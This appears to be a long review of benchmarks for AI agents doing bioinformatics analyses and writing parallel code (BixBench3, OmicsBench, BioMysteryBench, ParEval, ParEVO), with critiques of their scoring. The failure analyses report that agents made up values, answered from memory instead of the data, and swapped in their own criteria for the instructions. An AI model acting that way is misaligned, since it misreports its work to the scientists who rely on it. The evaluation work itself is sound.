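Koch and colleagues based the pass mark on expert ratings of 25 artifacts that the model GLM 5.2 produced. They set it at 0.80, the average score of the artifacts that the experts judged to have kept their main biological meaning. Unless all of those scores were identical, some artifacts that the experts accepted scored below 0.80 and would fail, so the benchmark may be stricter than the experts were.

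### BixBench3 scores and where pipelines break

Koch and colleagues tested 13 models, and Edison Scientific has added newer ones to its leaderboard. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | Edison Scientific, October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with a fallback model) | 0.515 | Edison Scientific, September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | Edison Scientific, September 2026 |
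| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | Koch and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.47 | Koch and colleagues, August 2026 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.46 | Koch and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | Koch and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | Koch and colleagues, August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.00 | Koch and colleagues, August 2026 |

One task is worth 0.05, which is more than the gap between most neighbouring models. An attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average. Spending more did not reliably raise scores. Kimi K3 came second in August and cost about 58% less than models with similar scores.

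Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh largely because it broke the format rules in three tasks. In one, it replaced the required column names with its own labels, and the grader treated the columns as missing. Without those three tasks, Opus 5 scores 0.455, nearly tied for first with GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.458.

Scores varied most with the amount of data. Models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 gigabytes, and 0.10 on larger ones. Scores also varied by field, with microbiology among the highest and neuroscience among the lowest, but 20 tasks across nine fields are too few to separate a field's difficulty from the size of its files.

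The length of the analysis had a less regular effect. The pass rate was 0.30 for artifacts that come directly from raw data, 0.44 for those two steps away, and 0.24 for those three or more steps away. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate, which fits the low rate at three or more steps but doesn't explain why the rate was higher at two steps than at one. One possible reason is that small errors in a table of counts need not change the list of strongly affected genes derived from it.

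Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each attempt with up to ten types of failure. Stopping too early was about 2.0 times as common in the lowest-scoring group as in all attempts, and repeating a failed command was about 2.2 times as common. Of the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group, one stopped too early and none got stuck repeating a command. Missing software, skipped samples and made-up values were also more common in the lowest-scoring group.

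Models with more failure labels had much lower scores (rank correlation −0.92), but GPT-5.5 had the grades when it assigned the labels. The grades may have biased it toward finding faults in failed runs.

### One analysis as a conversation

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) divides each analysis into subtasks and presents them one at a time in a single session, as a scientist might do with an assistant, whereas BixBench3 gives the agent all of its instructions at once. OmicsBench appeared in October 2026 and has 97 tasks with 662 subtasks, all based on published studies. The agent keeps its earlier files and reasoning and has 30 minutes for each turn. The datasets are much smaller than those in BixBench3, at 8.4 gigabytes or less.

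One public task concerns a rare type of cell in the human kidney. Its subtasks appear in this order:

| Turn | Subtask | Builds on | Position in its chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the genes whose activity differs most between the rare cells and their ordinary neighbours | Nothing | 1 |
| 2 | Say whether four named genes become more or less active as a cell changes type | Turn 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Identify the proteins whose control over other genes switches on or off | Turn 1 | 2 |
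| 4 | Choose which biological processes the rare cells activate | Turn 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Check whether the DNA of the genes from turn 2 becomes more or less accessible | Turn 2 | 3 |

The fourth subtask comes late in the session but builds only on the first. Tasks like this let researchers ask whether agents do worse because the session is long or because they rely on their own earlier answers.

OmicsBench has 58 automatic graders for different kinds of answer. They give partial credit and accept alternative names for the same gene, such as CD274 and PD-L1. A subtask's score is the average over its graded parts, and a task's score is the average over its subtasks.

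Shaked and Nagisetty ran 12 models in the harness OpenCode. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and both scored within 0.02 of their OpenCode results. Opus 5 in OpenCode had the highest average, 0.57, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, 0.43.

Every combination of model and harness scored 0.06 to 0.12 lower on the second turn than on the first. Every combination also scored lower on subtasks that build on earlier answers than on those that do not. Shaked and Nagisetty plot the two effects separately, but the effects may overlap, because the first turn never builds on earlier answers and long chains of dependent subtasks can only end late in a session. Later subtasks may also be harder in themselves. A cleaner test would give the same subtask to a fresh agent along with the correct earlier answers.

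Even when subtasks are linked, an error in one does not always affect the next. In the kidney task, the second prompt names the four genes, so an agent that got the first subtask completely wrong could still answer the second.

### What retries recover

In a second set of runs, the agent had up to three attempts. The harness notified it when an answer scored below 0.7, without identifying the error. Average scores rose by between 0.09 and 0.13, reaching 0.67 for Opus 5 and 0.54 for Grok 4.3. The first retry helped more than the second.

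These gains are an upper limit on how much the feedback helped agents correct their analysis, because the recorded score is the best of the attempts and would tend to rise even if agents varied their answers at random. On multiple-choice subtasks, agents often guessed one option after another, so Shaked and Nagisetty left out the 177 subtasks graded only by multiple choice when they examined retries in detail. On the rest, agents reached a score of 0.7 in 15% to 24% of subtasks on the first attempt and in 22% to 34% within three attempts.

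### Habits and instructions

Shaked and Nagisetty also sampled 150 subtasks and had Claude Opus 5 compare each failed attempt with the answer key and describe what went wrong. A program then grouped similar descriptions, which gave 12 recurring mistakes in five families. The table leaves out Grok 4.3, which wrote answers from memory in half of its grouped failures.

| What the agents did | Share of grouped failures | Example |
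|---|---|---|
| Submitted too much | 37–55% | Listed the same number of top genes for every group when the subtask asked for the few that set each group apart |
| Used their own criterion | 22–34% | Tested only a list of candidate genes that the agent had written itself |
| Used a different procedure | 10–16% | Skipped the correction for many tests and reported several times too many genes |
| Relied on memory instead of data | 3–15% | Added well-known genes that the dataset did not support |
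| Submitted too little | 4–12% | Filtered two datasets so strictly that they had almost nothing in common |

Shaked and Nagisetty conclude that agents follow their own habits rather than the instructions. The second row supports this directly. Whether the first row does depends on how precise the request was, since "the few genes that set each group apart" gives no number. The kidney task contains both precise and vague wording. Its first subtask requires 15 genes in each direction and gives the exact formula for ranking them, while its third requires the protein whose activity is "most clearly lost". Only two other tasks are public and 94 are private, so outsiders cannot check how many failures followed from vague requests.

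The 12 mistakes also cover only 42% of the failed attempts. Most of the others were too unusual to group. Opus 5 gave fairly consistent labels when it repeated a similar exercise (Cohen's kappa 0.76), but nobody compared its judgments with a person's.

### BioMysteryBench and human experts

BixBench3 and OmicsBench take their answers from published analyses, which can contain errors. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a suite of 99 questions whose answers do not depend on anyone's analysis. For example, an agent has to find which gene the experimenters disabled in a set of samples, or which virus had infected a patient. The experimenters know which gene they disabled, and a separate laboratory test identified the virus. The agent can use any method and is graded only on its final answer.

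Up to five experts attempted each question. Anthropic calls 76 of the questions human-solvable because at least one expert answered each correctly. No expert correctly answered any of the other 23. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the human-solvable questions and 23.5% on the others, where the stronger Claude Mythos Preview reached 30%.

Anthropic concludes that current models perform on par with human experts and sometimes outperform a panel of five, but the panel's results are harder to compare with the model's than this suggests. The panel solved 76 of 99 questions (77%), while Opus 4.6 averaged about 65% on all 99. This comparison favours the experts, because the panel gets credit if any member succeeds, whereas the model's figure is an average over single attempts. On the 23 hard questions, the comparison favours the model. Anthropic chose them because the panel had failed to solve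 them, so any correct answer beats the panel, and a second panel would probably have solved some of them too.

Opus 4.6's successes on the hard questions were also less reliable. Each model tried every question five times. Of the human-solvable questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in four or five attempts. Of the hard questions it solved at least once, it solved 44% in four or five attempts and another 44% in only one or two. These percentages are consistent with nine solved hard questions, so a few lucky guesses could account for much of the result.

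More recent models do better on the suite. In November 2026, Vals AI (2026), an independent tester, ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 81.11%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.63%. Its percentages fit a total of 270 attempts, which is not a multiple of 99, so it probably used a different selection of questions and its scores may not be comparable with Anthropic's.

### Missing biology, poor coding or ignored instructions

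Most failures in BioCoder came from poor coding, mainly invalid syntax. Coding failures in BixBench3 instead occur when agents install software, process very large files or try to recover from a failed command. Agents would also need these skills to manage long computations outside biology.

The evidence that agents ignore instructions is also good. In OmicsBench, agents replaced specified criteria, and in BixBench3, Opus 5 changed column names. The BixBench3 results changed a great deal when Koch and colleagues left out the affected tasks, so the renaming clearly affected them. The OmicsBench evidence covers many more models but depends on a language model's reading of the transcripts.

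Gaps in a model's biological knowledge are harder to detect. In BioAgent Bench, GPT-5.2 searched for bacteria in a database of viruses. This looks like a gap in biological understanding, but Fa and colleagues attribute it to the model relying on filenames and whatever was at hand. Shao and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's BixBench score by 19 points by adding bioinformatics skills, but some of those skills encode the benchmark's own conventions. In BioMysteryBench, Anthropic found that broad biological knowledge helped Opus 4.6 solve questions that the experts could not.

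BixBench3's prompts specify the method, which removes many of the decisions that require biological knowledge, so it can't settle whether models can make them. OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro leaves more of these decisions to the agent. According to Koch and colleagues, it has 129 problems with simulated data that may contain errors, and each requires 3 to 13 dependent statistical decisions. *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports a 28.7% pass rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.48 on BixBench3. The two scores use different scales, but the low pass rate suggests that even models that can carry out an analysis are still weak at choosing one.

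### Analyses with more than one defensible answer

A low score on these suites can also mean that the agent made a different but reasonable choice. Shao and colleagues examined all 205 BixBench questions and revised 67 of them. Some questions were ambiguous. One question about differences "across all comparisons" left unclear whether a gene had to differ in every comparison or just one. Some answers depended on the version of a database the original analyst had used.

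Some reference answers were doubtful. One question asked about the severity of COVID-19, but the reference analysis also counted unrelated side effects such as reactions at an injection site. In another case, the file of chromosome lengths for the zebra finch was identical to the one for the jackdaw. Shao and colleagues report their own score on this benchmark, which gives them a reason to find faults in it, but anyone with the files can check these examples.

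The revised questions do not explain all the low scores. The full system missed only 36 of the 205 original questions, so it gave the expected answer to at least 31 of the 67 that Shao and colleagues later revised. Many of the faults in those questions must therefore have been mild, or the system's notes on BixBench's conventions must have covered them.

Later suites deal with the problem in different ways, each at some cost:

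- BixBench3 specifies the method, so a different result is more likely to be a mistake. It does not test whether the agent can choose a method, and it inherits errors in the original papers.
- BioAgent Bench uses a language model as the grader, which can accept several valid pipelines. The grader can also reward work that only looks plausible.
- BioMysteryBench asks questions with independently known answers. This rules out many of the questions that biologists most want to answer, such as why a drug works for some patients and not others.
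- GeneBench-Pro uses simulated data, for which the designers know the truth. Simulated data may be tidier than the real thing.

The objection is therefore strongest for the original BixBench and weaker for BixBench3, where the method is fixed and experts checked a sample of the grades. OmicsBench falls between them, because some of its subtasks state an exact rule and others leave room for judgment.

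*Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (Pham and Hy, 2026) reviews 109 systems and 28 benchmarks or other evaluation resources, and argues that evaluators should judge the whole workflow instead of only the final answer. Its scale has five stages: an illustrative output, a demonstrated run, a computation that others can repeat, a scientific evaluation of the result, and a new experiment that tests it. The review finds that agents' ability to plan and run tools has advanced faster than the means of repeating and checking their work. BixBench3 already requires each agent to write a methods file detailed enough for another researcher to repeat the analysis, but the file does not count towards the score.

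## ParEval

*Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (Nichols, Davis et al., 2024) introduced ParEval, which poses each problem once as ordinary code and six times as parallel code. This allows a closer comparison with ordinary coding than in bioinformatics, where it is hard to tell whether a model failed because of the biology or the coding. Every model tested scored much lower on the parallel versions.

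### One problem written three ways

One ParEval problem takes a list of numbers and replaces each with the smallest number up to that point. The list 8, 6, −1, 7, 3, 4, 4 becomes 8, 6, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1. A serial program, which does one thing at a time, needs a single loop that compares each number with its left neighbour and keeps the smaller:

```cpp
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    x[i] = std::min(x[i], x[i-1]);
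```

OpenMP is often the simplest way to run such a loop in parallel. It extends C++ with instructions for the compiler. The line `#pragma omp parallel for` above a loop divides the loop's iterations among threads, which run at the same time on different processor cores and share memory.

In this case the extra line breaks the program. Suppose one thread takes the first four numbers and another takes the last three. The thread with the last three starts by comparing 3 with its left neighbour, which is 7 unless the other thread has already replaced it with −1. If it is still 7, the list ends in 3, 3, 3 instead of −1, −1, −1. Because of this error, called a race condition, the program can be right on one run and wrong on the next.

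In a correct version, each thread finds the running minimum of its own share, waits for the others, and then lowers its numbers to the smallest value in any earlier share:

```cpp
#pragma omp parallel
{
    int t = omp_get_thread_num();
    for (int i = start[t] + 1; i < start[t+1]; i++)
        x[i] = std::min(x[i], x[i-1]);
    low[t] = x[start[t+1] - 1];     // smallest value in this share
    #pragma omp barrier             // wait for the other threads
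    float earlier = INFINITY;
    for (int s = 0; s < t; s++)
        earlier = std::min(earlier, low[s]);
    for (int i = start[t]; i < start[t+1]; i++)
        x[i] = std::min(x[i], earlier);
}
```

MPI is the standard method for programs that run on several machines. Its processes have separate memories and exchange messages. If each process already holds its share of the numbers in an array called "part", of length m, the core of the program is:

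```cpp
for (int i = 1; i < m; i++)
    part[i] = std::min(part[i], part[i-1]);
MPI_Exscan(&part[m-1], &earlier, 1, MPI_FLOAT, MPI_MIN, MPI_COMM_WORLD);
if (rank > 0)
    for (int i = 0; i < m; i++)
        part[i] = std::min(part[i], earlier);
```

The `MPI_Exscan` call gives each process the smallest value held by the processes before it. A full program must also send each process the right numbers and collect the results. If two processes each wait for a message from the other, they wait forever (a deadlock). A correct program can still gain nothing from running in parallel if sending the numbers takes longer than comparing them.

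Even a correct parallel version goes through most of the numbers twice, so using two threads speeds it up very little, and 32 threads can make it only about 16 times as fast as the serial loop.

### Sixty problems and seven execution models

ParEval has 12 types of problem: sorting, searching, histograms, graphs, geometry, Fourier transforms, dense linear algebra, sparse linear algebra (on matrices that are mostly zeros), scans (running calculations, such as a running total or minimum), reductions (which combine a list into one value, such as a sum), transforms (which apply the same operation to every number) and stencils (which update each point of a grid from its neighbours).

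Each of the 12 problem types has five problems, and each problem has one prompt for each of seven execution models, or ways of writing and running the code. That makes 420 prompts, 60 serial and 360 parallel.

| Execution model | How it divides the work | Largest run in ParEval |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | One thread does everything | 1 thread |
| OpenMP | Threads share memory on one machine | 32 threads |
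| Kokkos | The same, through a C++ library with its own arrays | 32 threads |
| MPI | Processes with separate memories exchange messages | 512 processes |
| MPI+OpenMP | Processes exchange messages, and each has several threads | 4 processes with 64 threads each |
| CUDA | Many small threads run on an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) | Depends on the problem |
| HIP | The same, on an AMD graphics processor | Depends on the problem |

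Each prompt contains a short description, example inputs and outputs, the lines that load the necessary libraries, and the first line of the function. Nichols and colleagues kept the seven prompts for each problem as similar as the execution models allow. The prompts differ mainly in the name of the execution model and the type of array, since Kokkos has its own array type and GPU code usually uses raw memory addresses.

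ParEval uses variations on familiar textbook problems to make memorised answers less useful. For example, one task asks for running totals from the end of the list instead of the beginning. The prompts have been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

### How the harness checks a program

The harness inserts the model's function into a hand-written test program, compiles it and runs it. Nichols and colleagues also wrote a sequential solution to each problem, which serves as the reference and the speed baseline. The model's function fails if it does not compile, returns a different result or takes more than three minutes.

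A generated program also fails if it does not use the requested execution model. A model that answers the OpenMP prompt for the running minimum with a two-line serial loop gets no credit, even though the loop's output is correct. Without this rule, a model could get a high parallel score by writing only serial code.

The harness applies the rule by searching the program's text for certain strings. This catches purely serial answers but doesn't show whether the parallel part of a program does any useful work. A program that divides a trivial step among 32 threads and does the rest on one would probably pass. Its low speed would reveal this, which is one reason for ParEval's other two scores.

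### Speedup and efficiency

A program's speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the program's own. A model may write several programs for a prompt, some faster than others, so Nichols and colleagues defined speedup@k as the expected speedup of the fastest of k programs. For one prompt it is

speedup@k = Σ [C(j−1, k−1) / C(N, k)] × (T* / Tⱼ)

Here N is the number of programs sampled, T* is the baseline's run time, Tⱼ is program j's run time, and the sum runs over all N programs from slowest to fastest. The fraction in square brackets is the chance that program j is the fastest of k picked at random, because the other k − 1 must all come from the j − 1 slower ones. The benchmark score is the average over all prompts, measured with a fixed number n of threads or processes.

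Suppose a model writes three programs with speedups of 1, 4 and 10. Speedup@1 is the expected speedup of one program picked at random, which is (1 + 4 + 10)/3 = 5. Speedup@2 is the expected speedup of the faster of two programs picked at random. The faster programs in the three possible pairs have speedups of 4, 10 and 10, so speedup@2 is (4 + 10 + 10)/3 = 8.

Efficiency@k is speedup@k divided by n. On 32 threads, a speedup@2 of 8 is an efficiency of 8/32, or 0.25. An efficiency of 1 would mean that 32 threads made the program 32 times as fast. Some problems cannot get near that, such as the two-pass running minimum, which has a limit of about 0.5.

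The formula requires a speedup for every program, including incorrect ones. If an incorrect program counts as zero, the score mixes correctness with speed. Adding a fourth, incorrect program to the example would then lower speedup@1 from 5 to 3.75, even though the other three programs run as fast as before.

### Results in 2024

The University of Maryland's *ParEval Leaderboard* (2024) lists ParEval scores alongside HumanEval scores. All figures are for a single attempt (pass@1), and the parallel column averages the six parallel execution models. The table shows eight of the leaderboard's 11 language models.

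| Model | ParEval parallel | ParEval serial | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.6% | 76.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4 | 37.8% | 76.1% | 84.1% |
| Phind-V2 | 32.1% | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.1% | 59.3% | 67.7% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 23.1% | 61.6% | 46.3% |
| StarCoderBase | 18.6% | 51.7% | 30.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 15.3% | 48.4% | 29.9% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 10.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 22.6 points on HumanEval, but the two were level on ParEval's serial prompts. GPT-3.5 was 1.8 points ahead on the parallel prompts, which is about six of 360, so it is safer to call this a tie. CodeLlama-34B did much better than CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval but worse on parallel code.

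The 11 models still rank in a broadly similar order on the two benchmarks. The rank correlation between HumanEval and the parallel score is 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. Phind-V2's HumanEval score may be too high, because its training data is private and could include HumanEval problems.

Nichols and colleagues found that GPT-4 and CodeLlama-34B often wrote the same program in most or all of their 20 attempts, and suggest that this confidence lowers their scores when the answer is wrong. But repetition helps just as much when the answer is right, so it can't explain a lower average unless these models' most common answers are also wrong more often.

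OpenMP was generally the easiest parallel execution model. GPT-4 solved about 60% of the OpenMP prompts, compared with 76% of the serial ones. MPI and MPI+OpenMP were generally the hardest, with the GPU models in between. Kokkos came just behind OpenMP for the stronger models but was difficult for small ones, perhaps because there is less Kokkos code to learn from. Nichols and colleagues argue that a parallel program is harder to write the more it differs from the serial one. OpenMP sometimes needs only one extra line, while MPI usually requires planning how to distribute the data.

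Models did best on transforms, in which each number can be handled separately. They generally did worst on sparse linear algebra, because the non-zero entries are scattered unevenly and hard to divide equally. Scans and sorting were also among the weakest problem types. This surprised Nichols and colleagues, since parallel methods for both are well known and MPI and OpenMP have built-in scan operations.

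The programs were also inefficient. GPT-4 had the best average speedup (20.28) and efficiency (0.13), while CodeLlama-34B had the lowest efficiency (0.06). Nichols and colleagues excluded search problems from these averages because a parallel search can stop as soon as any thread finds the item, so it may run far more than 32 times faster on 32 threads.

The ParEval paper concludes that the models' parallel code is generally inefficient even when it is correct. The efficiency of 0.13 overstates the problem if wrong programs count as zero, because the correct ones would then average roughly a third. It was also measured at the largest number of threads or processes in each test, where efficiency is usually lowest. Taking the best result over all thread and process counts gave higher efficiencies and about the same speedups.

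### Translating working code

In a second experiment, Nichols and colleagues gave a language model a correct program in one execution model and had it rewrite the program in another. For example, one prompt contained a serial function that adds up the smaller of each pair of numbers from two lists, followed by the first line of an OpenMP version. They tested translation from serial to OpenMP, serial to MPI, and CUDA to Kokkos.

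CodeLlama-7B solved 20% of the OpenMP problems from a description and 52% when given the serial code. With the serial code, every model improved on MPI, all but GPT-3.5 improved on OpenMP, and all but the two GPT models improved on Kokkos.

CodeLlama-7B's 52% is slightly higher than its 48.4% on the serial prompts, so many of its OpenMP failures must have come from being unable to solve the problem in any form. GPT-3.5 solved far more of the serial problems on its own, so the serial code gave it less new information.

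The translated programs were usually no faster than the ones written from scratch. A correct serial program shows what to compute but not how to divide the work well. The translation tasks also involved single functions rather than whole projects. According to the University of Maryland's *Parallel Code Foundry* page, the models that the laboratory later tested on whole projects had great difficulty producing translations that compiled.

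### What the serial and parallel comparison shows

ParEval's serial and parallel prompts have the same task, examples, language and reference solution, a control that BioCoder lacked. GPT-4 scores 76% on the serial prompts and 38% on the parallel ones. This difference cannot come from weak C++, a long prompt or a misunderstanding of the problem, and a mistake in the reference solution would lower both scores.

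The comparison does not show why parallel code is harder. The training data may contain too little of it. But parallel problems can also be inherently harder because they need a different algorithm, as the running minimum does. A parallel answer can also fail in more ways, including races, deadlocks and breaking the rule against serial code. Human programmers would probably score lower on the parallel prompts too, but nobody has measured by how much.

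Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, tested another explanation, that the prompts leave out too much. They used HumanEval and the serial and OpenMP parts of ParEval. GPT-4.1 wrote a detailed, step-by-step description of each reference solution without copying its code. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open code model:

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval serial | ParEval OpenMP |
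|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Most detailed | 86.0% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

With detailed prompts, the gap between serial and OpenMP shrank from 13.3 points to 1.6. But high scores were almost guaranteed, because Zi and colleagues had rewritten or regenerated the prompts until this same model solved each problem at least 80% of the time. 19 of the 60 OpenMP prompts and six of the serial ones needed this extra work.

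The detailed prompts also reveal the method. For the running minimum, a step-by-step description would include dividing the list, finding the minimum of each part and correcting the later parts. Choosing those steps is most of the skill in parallel programming, so the experiment mainly shows that Qwen could write OpenMP code when given the algorithm.

Vague wording is unlikely to be the main problem with the original prompts. When Zi and colleagues removed the description, leaving only the function's first line and the libraries, Qwen still solved 48.3% of the OpenMP problems, compared with 28.0% of HumanEval. ParEval's function names, such as "prefixSum", give a lot of information about the task.

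### Training on more parallel code

If models do badly because they have seen too little parallel code, training them on more of it should help. For *HPC-Coder-V2*, Chaturvedi, Nichols and colleagues (2024) collected 125,000 snippets from open-source projects, mostly in languages common in high-performance computing. They had four language models write roughly 122,000 problems with solutions, using the snippets as inspiration. They then trained three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model, on this dataset and two general ones.

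| Model | ParEval serial | ParEval parallel |
|---|---|---|
| HPC-Coder-V2-1.3B | 54.7% | 23.5% |
| HPC-Coder-V2-6.7B | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 73.6% | 30.4% |
| HPC-Coder-V2-16B | 72.8% | 34.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 39.6% |

The 6.7-billion-parameter version of HPC-Coder-V2 slightly outscored Phind-V2 on parallel code, although Phind-V2 is five times its size. The comparison with Magicoder is more informative, because both models started from the same DeepSeek-Coder family and trained on some of the same general data. HPC-Coder-V2 scored 2.9 points higher than Magicoder on parallel code and 6.4 points lower on serial code. The gap between its serial and parallel scores is smaller than Magicoder's, but more than half of the reduction comes from its lower serial score.

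In a separate test, Chaturvedi and colleagues varied only the number of MPI examples in the training set, from none to 12,000. The smallest model got better at MPI up to about 6,000 examples, then levelled off and eventually declined. The 6.7-billion-parameter model performed about the same throughout.

The source of the examples mattered more. Models trained on problems written by Llama-3-70B scored up to six points higher on parallel code than models trained on problems written by DBRX, another model. A shortage of examples is therefore not the whole explanation, at least for examples of this kind. The experiment does not show whether a large supply of expert MPI code would have helped the bigger model.

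### Why Claude Opus 4.5 passed 5%

The official leaderboard dates from 5 March 2024, so newer scores come from other groups. The largest recent set is in *ParEVO* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a project by researchers at Yale and Google DeepMind. They trained models to use ParlayLib, a C++ library of ready-made parallel operations such as sorting and filtering, and added ParlayLib and Rust versions of the problems to ParEval.

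With ParlayLib, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that compiled 97% of the time but passed only 5% of the time. This looks absurd, but the same paper's OpenMP results help explain it. Gemini-2.5-Parlay is Yang and colleagues' version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra training.

| Model | ParlayLib: compiled | ParlayLib: passed | OpenMP: compiled | OpenMP: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 5% | 97% | 7% |
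| GPT-5 Thinking | 93% | 5% | 95% | 6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 25% | 23% | 78% | 72% |
| Gemini-2.5-Parlay | 81% | 58% | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 61% | 41% | 91% | 65% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 80% | 27% | 97% | 26% |

The unfamiliar library does explain Gemini-3-Pro's low score. Its score fell from 72% with OpenMP to 23% with ParlayLib, but in both cases 92% of the programs that compiled passed. The model could solve the problems but often got ParlayLib's names or types wrong, so those programs did not compile.

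Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 show the opposite pattern, since almost all of their code compiled but very little of it passed. ParlayLib cannot be the reason, because both models did just as badly with OpenMP, the execution model with which language models generally do best.

Lack of ability is not a convincing explanation either. StarCoder2-15B, a much weaker model from 2024, passed 26% with OpenMP. GPT-5 passed 77.39% of the 115 problems on concurrent code in *CONCUR* (2026) on the first attempt. *CONCUR* is a different test and does not measure speed, but a model that does this well on it should solve more than 6% of ParEval's OpenMP problems.

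That leaves the test setup as the most likely explanation. Yang and colleagues give no reason for the scores. The WildAlg GitHub page for *ParEVO* lists scripts that collect answers from Gemini and from locally run models, but none for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The harness may have failed to find the code in these models' replies and tested an empty function instead. In C++, an empty function usually compiles and does nothing, so nearly all the programs would compile and very few would pass. This is a guess that only the saved programs could confirm.

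Other ParEval results depend on the setup too. *OptiML* (2026) reports 10.46% for GPT-5.1 and 4.74% for HPC-Coder-V2 on the CUDA prompts. Chaturvedi and colleagues had measured between 23.5% and 34.1% for HPC-Coder-V2 across all the parallel execution models, and its CUDA results were among the better ones. Scores from two papers are therefore not necessarily comparable, even if both used ParEval.

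### Why an average speedup of 107 is misleading

Yang and colleagues' main result is an average speedup of 107 for Gemini-2.5-Parlay with ParlayLib. Their tests used 32 threads, so parallelism alone can't account for it. They attribute it to a few problems where their model used a much better algorithm than the baseline. In one of these, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, the baseline used slow nested loops. Nichols and colleagues described ParEval's baselines as optimal, but this one clearly isn't.

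A few extreme values can dominate an ordinary average. Suppose a model's programs run 4 times as fast as the baseline on 58 problems and 6,000 times as fast on one. The average speedup is about 106, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the 59 values and takes the 59th root, is 4.5. Gemini-2.5-Parlay's geometric mean was 6.33, and it fell to 3.74 after Yang and colleagues removed programs with speedups above 32.

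The ParEval paper favors the ordinary average because it gives the speedup a user can expect on a randomly chosen task. That is mathematically right, but few users would call this average a typical result.

The geometric means also have a flaw. For Claude Opus 4.5 with ParlayLib, the arithmetic mean is 0.42 and the geometric mean is 1.13, but a geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. The figures are consistent with counting a failed program as 0 in the arithmetic mean and as 1 in the geometric mean. A model that failed every problem would then have a geometric mean of 1, as if its programs ran as fast as the baseline.

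The paper's abstract states that ParEVO outperforms Gemini-3-Pro, but the result depends on the library. With ParlayLib, Gemini-2.5-Parlay passed 58% of the time and Gemini-3-Pro passed 23%. With OpenMP, Gemini-3-Pro passed 72% of the time, with a higher average speedup (445) and a slightly higher geometric mean speedup (6.75) than Gemini-2.5-Parlay with ParlayLib. A programmer who doesn't need ParlayLib would do at least as well with Gemini-3-Pro, which was not fine-tuned for it.

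Training on ParlayLib examples made some models more reliable. On graph problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 42% to 76%, while its average speedup fell from 21.76 to 13.67, apparently because it learned to use safe library operations instead of riskier, faster code. The small model DeepSeek-Parlay relied too heavily on the library. On the convex hull problem, which asks for the smallest convex shape around a set of points, it repeatedly called a nonexistent ParlayLib function and never passed.

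Yang and colleagues also built an agent that writes programs, times them and improves the fastest. On one graph problem in Rust, its program was 4.1 times as fast as an expert's, but it ran slightly slower on 32 threads than on one. The expert's program gained only 12% from the extra threads. The agent's speedup therefore came from better code rather than useful parallelism, a difference that can't be seen from a speedup over a baseline alone.

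The highest pass rate in the study was also in Rust, 82% for Gemini-3-Pro. The geometric mean of its speedups was 0.69, so its typical program was correct but slower than the sequential baseline.

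## Later parallel computing suites that score speed

In 2024, correctness was enough to separate models on parallel code, because most of the parallel programs they wrote for ParEval were wrong. Newer models are often correct, so newer suites put more weight on speed. Speed is much harder to score reliably than correctness, and a faulty score can make a slowdown look like a speedup.

### Correct programs with no speedup

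In *Cross-Model Cross-Language AI Coding Agent Performance*, Cheng, Ringoot and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents serial versions of 12 textbook algorithms (five for sorting, four for graphs and three for searching) and asked them to write parallel versions in Python, Julia and C++. The agents ran on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Cursor's Composer 2.0. The researchers fed test results back until the code was correct, then asked for faster versions. They timed the programs on 32 threads.

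GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 both wrote correct sorting code in all three languages after one prompt, so a test of correctness alone would have scored them equally. But on lists of 10,000 numbers, none of GPT 5.4's 15 parallel sorts ran faster than its serial counterpart, while Sonnet's did in seven cases and Composer's in three.

The gains on graph algorithms were small. The best C++ result was 1.47 times the serial speed, an efficiency of about 0.05 on 32 threads. In Julia, the parallel version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm ran at 0.62 times the serial speed.

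The test conditions explain part of this. An efficient C++ program sorts 10,000 numbers in about a millisecond, and starting 32 threads can take as long. Programmers usually avoid this by sorting lists below a certain size serially, but the prompt forbade such cutoffs. Cheng and colleagues also timed each program only three times, so the speedup of 1.01 for one Julia graph search may be noise.

### What can go wrong with a speedup

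A speedup compares two running times, and both vary from run to run. Other programs compete for the processor, and chips change their clock speed as they heat up. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari et al., 2026) cites a study that re-timed programs from four benchmarks over 30 runs. Only 6.11% of the programs that the benchmarks had labelled as fast were significantly faster than the reference versions.

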